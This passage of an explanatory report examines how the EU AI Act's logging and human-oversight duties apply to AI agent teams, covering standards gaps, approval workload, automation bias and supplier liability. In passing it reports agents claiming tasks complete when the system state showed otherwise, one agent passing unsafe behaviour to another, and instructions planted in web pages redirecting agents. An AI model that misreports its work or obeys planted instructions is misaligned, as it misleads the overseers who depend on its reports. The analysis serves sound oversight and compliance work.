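These abilities are necessary only as far as they are "appropriate and proportionate", so the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it.

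The Act requires the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, to build in the means of oversight. The *deployer*, which uses the system, must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it.

### Which systems, and from when?

A system's use, rather than its architecture, determines whether it is high-risk under the EU AI Act, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices, in which AI can affect safety.

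A system that only packs boxes would probably not be high-risk. If it also assigned jobs to human packers based on their past speed, it would probably fall under the Annex III category for managing workers. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July 2026 that the Commission had published draft guidelines on such classifications.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The April paper by Nannini and colleagues uses the old legal starting date of August 2026.

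The same amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 12 and 14 do not apply directly, and allowed the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. A hierarchical controller used as a safety component in a warehouse robot will therefore come mainly under machinery law. The same kind of controller in an Annex III use, such as running part of a power grid, would still have to meet the two articles.

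### Standards written for one system at a time

The articles contain little engineering detail, so European standards bodies are writing technical standards to supply it. Once the EU has officially cited a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

Nannini and colleagues identify three subjects that the planned standards do not cover: agents that delegate to other agents, memory that gradually changes an agent's behaviour across sessions, and tools that an agent finds while running. A draft international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is similarly limited because it is written for systems that present separate outputs to a reviewer, whereas an orchestrator may combine the results of ten subagents without anyone seeing them individually.

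Assessing who might be harmed is also harder for a team of agents. An orchestrator's assessment might cover customers and packers but leave out the supplier's staff, whom a subagent emails about missing stock. ISO/IEC 42005, a standard for assessing an AI system's impact, has no method for combining the assessments of several agents.

Most drafts of the European standards were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they inferred much of this from each standard's published scope. The finished standards could still cover some of the missing subjects. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine, and this mention adds no new oversight duty.

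### Official advice from 2026

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was the first national framework specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment and to make people meaningfully accountable for it, including by choosing important checkpoints where a person must give approval.

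The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative develops standards, so it places no duties on companies. According to Nannini and colleagues, NIST recognised that people can't meaningfully supervise long-running autonomous processes in real time. If so, a rule that relies on constant supervision would fail for many agents.

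Spain's data protection authority also published guidance in February 2026. It advises that an agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take actions that affect individuals. The guidance is advice, but it interprets the EU's data protection law, which is already binding and enforced by the authority. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by ignoring it than by ignoring Singapore's framework or NIST's programme.

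### How much can one person approve?

If five agents take 40 actions each and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action, approving every action takes $5 \times 40 \times 30 = 6{,}000$ seconds, or 100 minutes. Approving a six-step plan at 30 seconds per step takes three minutes.

The reviewer also limits how fast the team can work. If each of the five agents could take two actions a minute unsupervised, the team could take ten, but the reviewer can approve only two. The supervised team would then complete no more actions than one unsupervised agent.

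Plan approval removes this bottleneck because each decision covers about 33 actions. But a manager who approves the step "book a courier" doesn't see which courier the agent picks, how much it pays, or whether it books twice. She also doesn't see the instructions that the orchestrator writes for its subagents, or instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. If the agents find a shelf empty and replan, they may no longer be following the six steps she approved.

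As a compromise, a person can approve the plan, any major change to it, and every action that nobody can undo. If 12 of the 200 actions are payments, bookings or emails to customers, approving them takes six minutes, or nine including the original plan. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough when those actions leave an unacceptable risk.

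They also suggest that the harness should hold back only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval. The carts could keep fetching items while the courier booking waits. The harness would need a record of which actions depend on which, and an agent could act too soon if that record omits a dependency.

Nannini and colleagues consider a rule such as "approve every payment" too crude, because it treats a routine £5 payment like an unusual one of £5,000. They would have software calculate the risk of each action from live information, including the model's confidence. Size and reversibility are reasonable inputs, but confidence is weaker because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence ratings often fail to separate successes from failures.

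### Do people catch the mistakes?

Syed and colleagues describe approval fatigue and automation bias as the typical problems of systems that wait for human approval, but they don't measure either. The best-known experiments on automation bias come from aviation research.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and all of them had instruments that were always right. Students with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without it. They followed the aid's wrong advice about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

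A second reviewer may not help much. In a 2000 follow-up, the same researchers and Bonnie Rosenblatt found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events that the aid hadn't reported. The crews worked together, so two people who judge separately, as the biometric rule requires, might do better.

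These results suggest that Article 14's requirement to make people aware of automation bias will have a limited effect. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) also criticises the requirement because it falls mainly on providers, even though the deployer's working conditions can cause the bias too, and because a court would find it hard to establish whether someone was "aware".

Some evidence on approval fatigue comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were probably correct, because many alerts were of little use. The figures therefore show that dismissing warnings can become routine, but not how often this harms patients.

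In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to still pay attention, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. The comparison is observational, so differences in the users and their tasks could explain part of the result.

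None of these studies measured how many harmful actions a person would miss while approving 200 actions by a team of agents. A deployer can measure this by adding fake requests that the reviewer should reject, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If a reviewer rejects 14 of 20 fake requests, approval alone lets through roughly 30% of mistakes of that kind.

### How well each design fits the duties

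A *modular agent* fits Article 14 most easily. A person can read its goal and plan, and can approve or block its actions at the tool executor. Its logs need more than the agent's own account of what it did, which may be false. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The harness should therefore check the result separately, for example by looking up the booking in the courier's system.

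An agent that uses long-term memory to learn from each session may gradually stop behaving like the system the provider assessed. To detect this, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at regular intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment.

A *multi-agent system* can easily produce the data for the logs Article 12 requires, because its messages and tool calls are already separate events. For the logs to be useful, developers have to give every agent's log the same run identifier and record which message led to which action. Article 14 is harder to meet, because the overseer needs a view of the whole team, a single queue for approvals and a stop signal that reaches every agent. Someone who supervises only the orchestrator could miss one worker agent passing unsafe behavior to another, which happened in the tests that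 Nannini and colleagues cite.

A *hierarchical controller* can easily log its observations, choices and actions, and it can meet the stop requirement if its designers gave it a safe way to halt. The hardest requirements for it to meet are that overseers understand the system and interpret its output. Unless its skills are named or its subgoals decoded, an overseer needs extra tools to tell what it is about to do. Designers would also have to combine a shield on the lower level with human supervision of the slower choices.

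If a controller keeps learning after its release, the law requires a new assessment for any substantial change, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. Freezing the networks prevents such changes, but each significant update then requires an assessment.

It is debatable how much Article 12 requires of the three designs. Nannini and colleagues interpret it as requiring logs that show why an agent chose one tool over another, and conclude that toolkits such as LangChain and AutoGen don't meet it. Article 12 itself refers to recording relevant events and doesn't mention reasons, so a good record of inputs, actions and results might be enough. If reasons are required, perhaps none of the three designs could comply, because even the reasons an agent writes down may not be the real ones.

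### Who answers for agents from different suppliers?

Suppose a warehouse company buys an orchestrator from one firm, a stock agent from a second and a scheduling agent for human packers from a third. The first legal question is whether this is one AI system or three. Nannini and colleagues say this depends on whether the suppliers market the agents independently or the agents serve only as internal components. The answer determines how many assessments are needed and who must do them.

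If an integrator combines the agents into a high-risk system and sells it under its own name, the integrator is the provider and must ensure that the whole system meets Articles 12 and 14. The warehouse company could also become the provider by putting its name on an existing high-risk system, changing it substantially, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original supplier would then no longer be the system's legal provider.

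The European Union's 2026 amendment specifies that this first supplier must share technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail with the new provider, and give it access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The warehouse company should therefore check for such a statement before it buys a general-purpose agent to manage its packers.

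A provider must also have written agreements with its suppliers of components and tools, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Under the amendment, companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

Written agreements work only if the provider knows its suppliers in advance. If an agent picks a price-checking service from an online registry during a run, the provider has no agreement with that service and has not covered it in its assessment. Nannini and colleagues found no standard or official guidance for this situation. A provider can avoid the problem by limiting agents to an approved list of tools, but the agents then lose some of the flexibility that made them attractive.

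Liability for damage is separate from compliance with the Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries, damaged property and lost data caused by defective software, even without proof of fault. Anyone harmed can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. For a late or wrong parcel, the companies' contracts will usually determine who pays.

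The person who approves a request can also be blamed if it goes wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A manager who has 30 seconds to judge each of 200 requests is in that position, particularly if the screen shows her the stock agent's answer but not the record behind it.
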